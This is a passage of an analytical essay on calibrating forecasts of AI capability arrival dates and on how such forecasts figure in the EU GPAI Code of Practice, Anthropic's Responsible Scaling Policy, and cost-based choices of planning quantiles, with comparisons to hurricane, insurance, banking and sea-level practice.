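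No test of this kind on Metaculus's arrival-date forecasts appears to be public. An analyst with the platform's past distributions could run one, since Augenblick and Rabin extend the result to many possible outcomes by summing movement and uncertainty reduction across them. As a rule of thumb, they recommend a data set with total movement of at least 3. If each AGI forecaster contributed 0.1 to 0.2, that would take 15 to 30 forecasters, and far more if their forecasts move together.

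### Large revisions and large news

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project made its largest revision. As late as August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Everyone who wrote the update now expects it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's revision can't fail the movement test, however large it was, because 2*p* − 1 is zero when *p* is 50%, so any move from there reduces uncertainty by exactly as much as it adds movement.

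In principle, major news can justify a large revision. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and then learns for certain whether it will happen. If movement is measured as the squared change in probability, one time in ten the forecast jumps to 100%, a movement of 0.81, and nine times in ten it drops to zero, a movement of 0.01. The average movement is 0.09, the same as the initial uncertainty (0.1 × 0.9). Jumps of 90 points are fine if they are rare enough and the evidence is strong enough. Going from 50% to 85%, for instance, requires evidence that is nearly six times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't.

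METR reported on Anthropic in November, after spending 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had gained points on an internal capability index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI that Lifland and colleagues use.

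That figure provides one of the few real tests of the project's distributions. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 in November 2026 below 4%. If the 1.7 is right, the result was therefore outside the 90% interval of every forecaster's model. But the 1.7 may be wrong. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests put the total speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, the 80% is explicitly a guess, and METR removed some of the supporting evidence from the public version.

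Lifland and colleagues based their new dates partly on the simulated futures from their old model that matched METR's estimate. This is standard Bayesian updating, but it relies on a small group of extreme simulations, where the model's assumptions matter most and nobody has tested them. They also consider the possibility that the model itself was wrong. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

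In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorses METR's findings but argues that people are updating on them too quickly. The findings are evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but they don't show how soon an AI that surpasses human researchers would lead to one that surpasses experts in every field, since data outside AI research may be much harder to collect. This objection seems strong against the project's 35–65% chance of such an AI before 2028, but much weaker against its forecast for AI research.

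Experiments don't settle who is right, because people both overreact and underreact to evidence. In a forecasting tournament on nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasts showed 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction on average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Forecasters who revise their dates every few months based on a handful of new benchmark results may well be overreacting, yet could still react too little to a real change in the pace of progress.

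*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many other forecasters revised their dates in response to the same report. A government that sees ten forecasts move to earlier dates in the same month should therefore count them as roughly one piece of evidence and look closely at the report behind them. It could also check how the same forecasters revise their probabilities on questions that resolve quickly. In the tournament, people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so these questions can reveal who overreacts long before anyone knows when AGI arrives.

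## Capability forecasts in AI rules and company safety frameworks

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecast dates by choice. AI companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to record forecast dates for their own models and show those dates to a regulator, which could later compare them with what happened. The comparison would mean little unless each forecast has a clearly defined target, an interval and a justified coverage level, and someone later scores it.

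### What the EU Code requires

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

The forecasting rules are in the safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. Its full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. For risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, each company defines levels of dangerous capability, called systemic risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Under Measure 1.1, the company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has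 reached.

These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Because of the word "may", a company could also give a single date. If it answers "2027 to 2029", it doesn't have to say whether that is a 50% or a 95% interval, and without knowing that, nobody can check its calibration.

The estimates can affect what a company is allowed to do. Under Measure 4.2, it has to act before proceeding with a model if the risks are unacceptable, or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon will be. The Code does not say how likely something must be to count as reasonably foreseeable. If a company's 10% quantile for reaching a tier is March and its median is the following January, it could defend either date as the one it foresees. Its choice would determine whether it has to add safeguards now or can wait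 most of a year.

Measure 3.1 has companies gather information that isn't about any particular model. One of the eight suggested methods is forecasting general trends, such as those in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use. These are inputs to AI progress, and forecasting them well doesn't guarantee a good forecast of capabilities. In the Metaculus tournament, the same crowd overestimated computing power and underestimated benchmark scores.

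Measure 4.1 of the Code contains the closest equivalent to a past-error interval. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including capability improvements after the assessment and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". For example, if its models had reached the last three tiers 4, 7 and 12 months before its median forecast dates, it would have good reason to prepare well before the next median date. But the Code sets no minimum margin and doesn't require companies to compare past estimates with outcomes.

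The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could make the comparison itself. Companies must give it unredacted copies of their frameworks, reassess the frameworks at least once a year and log every change, so the Office should accumulate a series of dated estimates. These would still be awkward to score, because a company that tests every six months learns only that a model crossed a tier sometime since the last test, which may not settle whether a narrow forecast interval was right. The company also controls part of the outcome, because it can train its next model sooner or later than planned.

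The record would grow slowly too. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. Suppose ten companies each make estimates for the four risks every company must assess (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation), and models take two years to reach each new tier. That would give 20 outcomes a year. If misses within a year have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.5, those 20 outcomes are equivalent to two to seven independent tests.

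### The AI Office and pooled forecasts

Measure 1.1 also lets companies base their estimates on forecasts or surveys produced with other companies. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed pooling anonymised forecasts once or twice a year. Pooling would let companies contribute without revealing their own plans and would give the AI Office a view of the whole industry.

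Anonymity would also make it impossible to tell which companies give intervals that are too narrow, unless the AI Office privately kept track of who had submitted what. A bigger problem is that the companies would be forecasting different things. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that the AI Office has to work with companies' own definitions, which are hard to compare. If one company's next cyber tier means helping beginners and another's means finding new software flaws unaided, the average of their dates isn't a forecast of either. A pool would work better with a shared target, such as a score on a test that all the companies run. It would also need to average probabilities instead of quantiles, because averaging quantiles would hide how much the companies disagree.

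The AI Office doesn't appear to have published a plan for pooled forecasts or a method for checking tier estimates. At its July 17 meeting, the GPAI Signatory Taskforce discussed how to learn from the way people use models after release, and what a company may do when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. CADE's summary of the meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, doesn't mention forecasts.

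The AI Office has been working on other matters. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office gained its enforcement powers on August 2 and sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24. In October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of who inside a company should be responsible for managing risk, with a detailed checklist. A similar document on Measure 1.1 could settle what a time range means.

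In November the AI Office presented a review of technological developments to an advisory body, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A review of recent developments can improve forecasts but doesn't replace them. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the office. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record.

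### Company frameworks and the pace of progress

By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI and Google signed the EU AI Act's GPAI Code, so they must give the AI Office tier estimates. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July how its safety work matches the Code. Companies don't have to publish the estimates, because the Code requires at most a public summary without sensitive commercial information. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer,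 has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Its main text defines several thresholds for dangerous capabilities but gives no dates for reaching them. Anthropic handles some legal requirements in separate documents, so its estimates for the AI Office may be in one of those.

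The policy still depends on a forecast. Anthropic will treat one of its thresholds, on the automation of AI research, as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Progress has to be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Nobody can observe the expected rate, so Anthropic has to estimate it.

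METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is close to this threshold. If METR's baseline is roughly right, a doubling is well inside the estimate's 95% interval, so the data aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The policy doesn't say how confident the company must be. If it required only a 10% chance of a doubling, it would very likely apply now, but it would not if it required 90%. For a model past this threshold, Anthropic promises an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions.

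How often a company should test its models also depends on how fast it assumes AI will progress. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it lengthened the maximum gap between evaluations from three months to six in October 2024. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the company wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That is a sensible reason, but longer gaps need larger margins. The table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow between tests at the three doubling times METR published in January 2026.

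| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.2 times |

A company that tested every six months and relied on the long-run trend would leave a margin for roughly twofold growth, but the time horizon might grow more than fourfold between tests. Although dangerous capabilities may grow at a different rate, the same calculation applies to any capability that grows exponentially.

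Anthropic's earlier policy included such a margin, a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The company admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it expected that it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its analysis that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

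How long the old sixfold buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. The current policy's example of doubled progress starts from a baseline in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, a combined ninefold increase. At that pace, the buffer would last almost ten months. At double the pace, an 81-fold increase in a year, it would last less than five months, and a model could use it up before the next six-monthly test.

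The current policy relies less on fixed intervals. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For a significantly riskier model that it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do this after recognising the risk. Rules like these are safer than a fixed schedule when progress speeds up, because a large jump in capability triggers a new assessment even if nobody predicted it. However, they don't specify how early the company should start building safeguards.

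Definitions can change before a forecast resolves, as they did for METR's tasks. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The April 2 version clarified what counts as doubling the rate of progress, and the May 26 version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic already scores one kind of dated prediction, the public goals for its own safety work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps a record of old goals and their outcomes. In February, the company set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as its outside bug hunters. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and it finished on October 6. The record is useful, but "moderate confidence" could mean 50% or 75%, and a company has more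 control over its own projects than over when a dangerous capability will emerge.

The table applies the same four checks to each forecast.

| Forecast | Target defined | Interval stated | Coverage level justified | Scored later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, date of exceeding the highest tier reached | Yes, by each company | Optional | Not required | Not required |
| EU Code, general trends | Left to each company | Not required | Not required | Not required |
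| Anthropic, doubled pace of AI progress | Partly | No | No | Not required |
| Anthropic, dated safety goals | Yes | No, confidence given in words | No | Yes |

Anthropic must review past decisions, changes in safeguards and missed safety goals in its risk reports. Adding a comparison of expected and actual capabilities would take little extra work.

### Why companies and regulators say so little

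Companies have good reasons to keep some forecasts private. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to comply with the law, protect trade secrets and privacy, and avoid publishing information that could help people cause harm. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) adds that too much detail about current protections could help attackers. Competitors could also use a forecast date for reaching a dangerous tier to estimate when the next major model will arrive.

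Confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding old forecasts than recent ones, since by 2029 a 2026 estimate for 2027 will reveal little about a company's plans. A company could also have an outside reviewer check the full record and publish only the number of hits and misses. Anthropic's rules for external reviews already let reviewers see nearly everything and publish their conclusions while keeping trade secrets confidential.

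Liability may also discourage companies from giving precise forecasts. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office is to understand information about future plans as subject to change. That protects a company whose date turns out to be wrong. The protection is less clear for a company that gave a 20% chance of reaching a tier early, prepared for a later date and then had an accident. The AI Office might treat the 20% as proof that the company foresaw the risk. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer a vague range, especially now that the office can demand documents and request corrective measures.

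The thresholds are also hard to measure. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time for AI research, but found it increasingly difficult to rule this out without subjective judgement. If the company can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, a precise date for the crossing would be misleading. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which discusses the February rewrite that loosened some of the policy's commitments, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. By the same reasoning, publishing a wide interval is better than publishing none.

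Regulators have few staff and AI changes quickly, so they have left companies to choose most of the method. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of the choices behind safety claims, which would make those choices visible without dictating them. The classification could easily include coverage levels.

### International assessments

Governments also draw on assessments that no company controls. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the scientific evidence, with contributions from over 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the report sets out specific scenarios and forecasts to help decision-makers understand possible outcomes, but makes no specific policy recommendations.

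Even a perfect capability forecast would leave much of the risk uncertain. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains that AI can help people create biological and chemical threats, for instance by troubleshooting experiments. But the report finds substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, because there are also practical barriers to producing such weapons.

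Some researchers would rely less on probabilities. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), written in a personal capacity and published on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the likelihood and severity of many AI harms are too hard to estimate with confidence. There is little historical evidence, models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests doesn't always predict their behaviour in use. The paper recommends that governments also make society more resilient by reducing its vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and staying able to adapt.

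This argument is strong for rare catastrophes, which may never produce enough outcomes to test a forecast. It is weaker for capability forecasts, because many resolve within a year or two and their past errors give at least a rough idea of how wide the next interval should be. Resilience also takes time to build. A government that wants to protect hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted cyberattacks still has to decide which systems to repair first and how soon to finish the work.

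## Choosing a coverage level for a governance decision

How soon a government should finish preparing depends on how much it loses by being early or late. If it secures its hospitals' computers a year before attackers can use AI to break into them, it pays for a year of upkeep it didn't need. If it finishes a year late, the hospitals are exposed for that year. A planner can use a rough ratio of these two losses to calculate which quantile of the forecast to prepare for, instead of choosing 80% or 90% out of habit.

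### From costs to a quantile

Suppose each month of being early costs one unit and each month of being late costs *k* units. A planner chooses a date *d* for a safeguard to be ready, and *F*(*d*) is the probability that the dangerous capability arrives by then. Postponing *d* by a month saves one unit if the capability arrives after *d* and costs *k* units if it arrives before. Postponing is worthwhile until the expected saving, 1 − *F*(*d*), has fallen to the expected cost, *k* × *F*(*d*). The best date is therefore the one at which

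*F*(*d*) = 1/(1 + *k*)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early (*k* = 9), the planner should prepare for the 10% quantile of the arrival date. If the two are equally bad, the planner should use the median.

The date in this calculation depends on one quantile, so the upper end of a prediction interval doesn't affect it. The upper end can still help with budgeting, because it shows how long the government might have to maintain a safeguard before needing it. Anyone who simply prepares for the lower end of a published interval is accepting a cost ratio, probably without knowing it.

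| Published interval | Lower end | Cost ratio *k* that justifies preparing for it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% quantile | 3 |
| 80% | 10% quantile | 9 |
| 90% | 5% quantile | 19 |
| 99% | 0.5% quantile | 199 |

The lower end of a forecast interval also needs its own check. A well-calibrated 90% interval misses 10% of the time, and if every miss is a capability arriving early, the lower end is too late 10% of the time instead of the 5% expected when misses split evenly between the two ends.

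Weather forecasters have used this reasoning for decades. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) starts with a yes-or-no decision. If protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, the user should protect whenever the probability of the event is at least *C*/*L*. Someone who can spend 10 to avoid losing 100 should act on a 10% chance of rain. The paper then lets the user choose how much protection to buy, with each unit costing *C* and each unprotected unit of bad weather costing *L*. The best amount is the 1 − *C*/*L* quantile of the forecast. This is a high quantile because more bad weather is worse. A planner preparing for a dangerous capability needs a low quantile of the forecast date, because an earlier date is worse.

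A government should tell forecasters which quantile it wants. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated three people predicting a volatile asset price. One knew how the price was generated and always gave its true mean, while another always gave the same tiny number, 0.05. The person who always gave 0.05 had the lower average absolute error, because absolute error rewards medians rather than means. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast must either announce the scoring rule beforehand or ask for a specific quantity, such as a quantile. A planner with *k* = 9 can do both by asking for the 10% quantile and penalizing forecasters nine points for each month the forecast is too late and one point for each month it is too early. This score is proper and equals the planner's own loss.

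The quantile rule assumes that the harm from being late grows steadily with the delay. Sometimes, though, most of the harm comes from being late at all, for instance if thieves need only one night to copy a model. If any delay causes a fixed harm of *H* units, the planner should postpone only until the chance of the capability arriving in the next month, given that it hasn't arrived yet, rises to 1/*H*. Finding that point requires knowing the shape of the whole early part of the distribution, which three published quantiles describe poorly.

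### What overprecision does to a plan

Suppose a forecaster gives a lognormal distribution for an arrival date, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The median is 24 months and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the spread, is 0.6. The 10% quantile is

24 × exp(−1.28 × 0.6) ≈ 11 months

so a planner with *k* = 9 has the safeguard ready in 11 months. If the forecaster was overprecise and the spread should have been 0.9, the 10% quantile is really 7.6 months. The plan made for 11 months then has about a 20% chance of being late, double what the planner intended.

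| Cost ratio *k* | Intended chance of being late | Ready date, spread 0.6 | Ready date, spread 0.9 | Chance that the 0.6 plan is late if the spread is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16 months | 13 months | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 11 months | 7.6 months | 20% |
| 19 | 5% | 9 months | 5.5 months | 14% |
| 99 | 1% | 6 months | 3 months | 6% |

The same error in the spread raises the risk of being late proportionally more for cautious plans. A planner who wanted a 25% chance of being late gets 33%, which is tolerable, but one who wanted a 1% chance gets 6%.

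A planner who knows about the overprecision can correct for it. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues point out that users of unreliable forecasts should change the threshold at which they act, based on how often the event followed each forecast in the past. Here the forecaster's 3% quantile is close to the true 10% quantile, so the planner should prepare for the value at the forecaster's 3% quantile.

### Calibration for decisions

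Machine-learning researchers have asked how well calibrated a forecast must be for someone who only wants to make a decision with it. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call forecasts decision calibrated if, for a given set of loss functions and decision rules,

average loss calculated from the forecasts = average loss in reality

Decision makers who treat such forecasts as correct are guaranteed to do at least as well as they would under any other rule in the set and to know their average loss in advance.

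The overprecise forecast above nearly satisfies the first guarantee but badly fails the second. With *k* = 9, the planner expects an average loss of about 20 units, two of them from lateness. If the spread is really 0.9, the average is about 32 units, seven of them from lateness. Preparing for the correct date, 7.6 months, would reduce the total only to about 31, because the safeguard would then be ready too early more often. So the planner chose a fairly good date but badly underestimated the expected harm. A government that must set aside money for emergencies, or tell the public how safe it is, needs the second guarantee as well.

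Full calibration requires every probability in a forecast to be right, and the data needed to check this can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues show that far less data is enough for decision calibration, which applies when decision makers choose among a limited number of actions. A planner who can only start a safeguard now or wait a year needs reliable probabilities near the point where the choice changes. If the planner would start at anything above 10%, it makes no difference whether a stated 60% should have been 70%. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration can be impractical to compute even with two actions, but this matters less for AI forecasts because their records are short. A more important limit is that both kinds of calibration are about averages over many cases, so neither gives a government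 any guarantee about a single decision on one capability.

Some planners care less about the average result than about avoiding a very bad one. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that calibrated probabilities suit people who want the best average result, while prediction sets, such as intervals, suit people who want a result they can rely on with, say, 80% probability. People in the second group should choose the action whose worst outcome in the set is least bad.

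The set has to fit the decision. In the example with spread 0.6 and *k* = 9, both of these intervals have an 80% chance of containing the arrival date:

| 80% interval | Best ready date under the worst-case rule | Highest cost if the arrival falls inside |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 52 months (10% in each tail) | 15 months | 37 units |
| 7 to 41 months | 10 months | 31 units |

The standard interval gives a later date and a weaker guarantee. The other interval is better because it extends further towards early arrivals, where each month matters nine times as much, and leaves out some very late ones. Kiyani and colleagues derive the best prediction sets for the general case, and their method outperformed existing ones at the same level of safety in tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems. A planner can't work out the better interval from a published 80% interval alone, because doing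 so requires the rest of the distribution.

### Levels in other fields

US hurricane maps show a cone around the expected track of a storm's centre. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters build it from circles, each wide enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius grows from 25 nautical miles at 12 hours to 200 at five days. The cone is an interval based on past errors, with a fairly low coverage level, and the definition doesn't explain the choice of two-thirds. A single map can't suit both a hospital that needs two days to evacuate and a shop that needs an hour to close its shutters, because their decisions have very different consequences. The hospital may have to act even when it is outside the cone.

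The National Hurricane Center also describes measuring the cone's accuracy by how often a storm's whole five-day path stays inside it. This ignores most timing errors, because a storm that moves in the expected direction but much more slowly than forecast still counts as a success. Reviewers of AI scenarios sometimes likewise give credit when events happen in the predicted order but late. A planner who has to choose a date needs a measure that counts such delays as errors.

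European insurers must hold much larger margins. The rules quoted in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* set an insurer's required capital at a 99.5% confidence level over one year, so losses should exceed it about once in 200 years. The law firm Skadden's guide *The Standard Formula* (2024) says the requirement is meant to help insurers survive difficult periods and pay claims when due. Under the cost rule, 99.5% makes sense if a missing euro of capital does 199 times as much harm as an unneeded one. The German reinsurer Hannover Re sets itself a level of 99.97%, or one failure in about 3,300 years.

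Nobody has 200 years of relevant data, let alone 3,300. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, notes that the Napoleonic Wars had only just ended 200 years ago, and that cars, apartment blocks and digital finance have all appeared since. AI forecasters who quote a 0.5% quantile have the same problem and a far shorter record. The insurance level is not a measured frequency, but it is still useful as a common standard that makes every company hold a large reserve.

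Bank regulators chose a coverage level that they can partly check. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, each day a bank uses its model to estimate a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. An accurate model would have two or three misses, or days with larger losses, over 250 trading days. Supervisors count the actual misses and use that count to set a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement.

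| Misses in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00, or the supervisor may forbid the model |

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more misses, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of those whose true coverage is only 97%. Moving the cutoff to seven would reduce the first error to 1.4% but raise the second to 37.5%. No single cutoff keeps both errors low, so in the amber zone the bank must hold more capital while supervisors look for other evidence. Five misses in 250 imply 98% coverage, and under a bell curve the stated losses would have to be about 13% larger to reach 99%, which is why the capital multiplier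 rises by 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70.

An AI regulator could copy this design by requiring larger safety margins from companies whose capabilities often arrive before their stated 10% quantiles. The Basel guidance explains how to set the zones for other sample sizes. With 20 independent forecasts, amber would start at four early arrivals and red at eight. But a company whose "10%" quantiles were really 20% quantiles, as in the worked example, would be in the green zone 41% of the time. Banks get 250 results a year, so supervisors can correct a mistake quickly. An AI regulator might wait several years for 20 results, and errors shared across forecasts would weaken the test further.

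California's guidance on sea-level rise comes closest to the cost rule, because it sets the level by what a mistake would cost. Ainsworth, Hansch and colleagues (2018), in *recommended updates to the Coastal Commission Sea Level Rise Policy Guidance*, describe three levels:

| Tolerance for risk | Chance that the sea rises higher than planned for | Suitable projects |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk aversion | About 17% | Limited consequences, or easy to adapt |
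| Medium-high risk aversion | 0.5% | Greater consequences, or harder to adapt |
| Extreme risk aversion | No probability given | Irreversible loss, or serious harm to public health or safety |

People often asked why home builders should worry about a sea level rise with a 0.5% chance of happening. *Rationale for using the “medium-high risk aversion” sea level rise scenario* (Batha, 2019) gives two reasons: flooded homes are costly and hard to move, and new research on melting ice suggested the true chance was higher. Batha added that studying a high level doesn't oblige anyone to build for it. An owner can build for a moderate rise and agree in advance to adapt or remove the building if the sea rises faster.

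The California Ocean Protection Council (2018) included an extreme sea level scenario because its probabilities might understate the loss of Antarctic ice. The council's *Frequently Asked Questions State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) says that newer evidence makes that scenario physically implausible, so the council dropped it. The council also stopped attaching probabilities directly to its scenarios, because future sea levels depend on how much the world emits. It therefore abandoned its most cautious planning level after six years, even though sea level forecasting has far more physics behind it than AI forecasting does.

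### Three decisions about AI

Suppose a company is deciding when to retest a model that has a quarter of some dangerous level of ability, so two doublings remain. A forecaster treats METR's January 2026 doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the future doubling time. Two doublings would then take 262 days at the median but only 178 at the 10% quantile. With *k* = 9, the company should use the 10% quantile and test again within 178 days. Once only one doubling remains, it should test within 89 days. A fixed schedule therefore gives too many tests at first and too few as the model approaches the dangerous level. If the calculated interval is shorter than a round of testing takes, the company should act as if the model had already reached that level.

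The 10% chance applies to each gap between tests, so after four gaps the chance that a model has crossed the threshold between tests is up to 34%. Measurement error can raise the risk even more. If the test understated the model's ability by a factor of two, only one doubling remained, and the chance of crossing within 178 days is about 85% rather than 10%. Since METR's sampling error is often that large, the company would gain more from a better test than from a better forecast of the doubling time.

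A slow safeguard needs an earlier start. In the lognormal example with spread 0.6, the safeguard should be ready in 11 months, so if it takes exactly nine months to build, the government can wait two months. Few projects have such a certain duration. If the build time has a median of nine months and a spread of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, starting today leaves a 9% chance of being late, compared with 5% if the build takes exactly nine months, so the government has almost no time to wait. It can reduce the cost of an early start by doing slow, cheap work such as hiring and design first and buying equipment later.

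A burdensome restriction that is hard to reverse, such as a ban on training larger models, may need to start much later. If each month of restricting too early does three times as much harm as a month of restricting too late, *k* is one third and the right quantile is 75%. Under the same forecast that put the safeguard at 11 months, the restriction would then start at 36 months. Someone who expects a catastrophe would choose a much higher *k* and get an earlier date. The two sides could then see that they disagree about the harm of acting too early or too late, not about the forecast.

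The cost rule also leaves out the value of waiting for information. Suppose a ban causes a loss of 10 units, and a dangerous capability that arrives this year without a ban causes a loss of 50. With a 25% chance of arrival, the expected loss without a ban is 12.5 units, which justifies a ban now under the rule. But suppose tests next month will show for certain whether the capability is coming this year, and there is a 2% chance that it arrives before then. The expected loss from waiting is 1 unit for that risk, plus 2.3 for the 23% chance of having to impose the ban later. That total of 3.3 units is far less than the 10 lost by banning now, even though the probability of arrival was above the rule's threshold.

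That argument depends on being able to act after the tests. If a company is about to publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall, waiting is irreversible too. Briefly delaying the release keeps both options open and can be justified by a much lower probability than a permanent ban would require.

### Disputes about the method

A short record without misses is almost no evidence for very high coverage, so forecasters may never be able to check the quantiles that matter most. This is a good reason not to present extreme quantiles as if they had a track record. A regulator can instead use a quantile level between 10% and 25%, which a few dozen separate outcomes can roughly test, and then add a safety margin. The margin may be wrong, but if the regulator openly describes it as a judgement, people won't mistake it for a measured frequency.

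The losses from acting early or late are also uncertain, and they fall on different groups, with companies bearing much of the loss from acting early and the public bearing much of the harm from acting late. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that methods for quantifying AI's risks to society still have unsolved problems at almost every stage, from model structure to validation. California's planners have the same difficulty, and their 2024 guidance gives no formula for how much risk a project should accept.

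The best date isn't very sensitive to the ratio. Suppose that in the example with spread 0.6, a company thinks *k* is 4 and a regulator thinks it is 19.

| Ready date | Average cost if *k* = 4 | Average cost if *k* = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 months (best for *k* = 4) | 18.0 | 29.2 |
| 11 months (best for *k* = 9) | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| 9 months (best for *k* = 19) | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| 24 months (the median) | 25.3 | 87.1 |

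If both sides accept the 11-month date as a compromise, each side's loss is only about 5% above its minimum. Both would lose much more by preparing for the median, as planners do by default when a forecaster publishes a single date. The compromise works less well if one side thinks lateness would be catastrophic, because *k* might then be in the thousands.

Someone who wants early action could also exaggerate the uncertainty. Doubling the spread from 0.6 to 1.2 moves the 10% quantile from 11 months to 5 without changing the median. For a restriction with *k* below one, exaggerating the uncertainty delays action instead, so people on either side could benefit from wide intervals. The best protection is to settle the cost ratio before seeing the forecast and to score forecasters by the planner's own cost. If 0.6 were the correct spread, a forecaster who gave 1.2 would score about 17% worse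 on average. That penalty takes years to show up, so until then a regulator should ask for the past errors that justify the width. If the forecaster can't produce any, the width is an opinion, though it may still be right.

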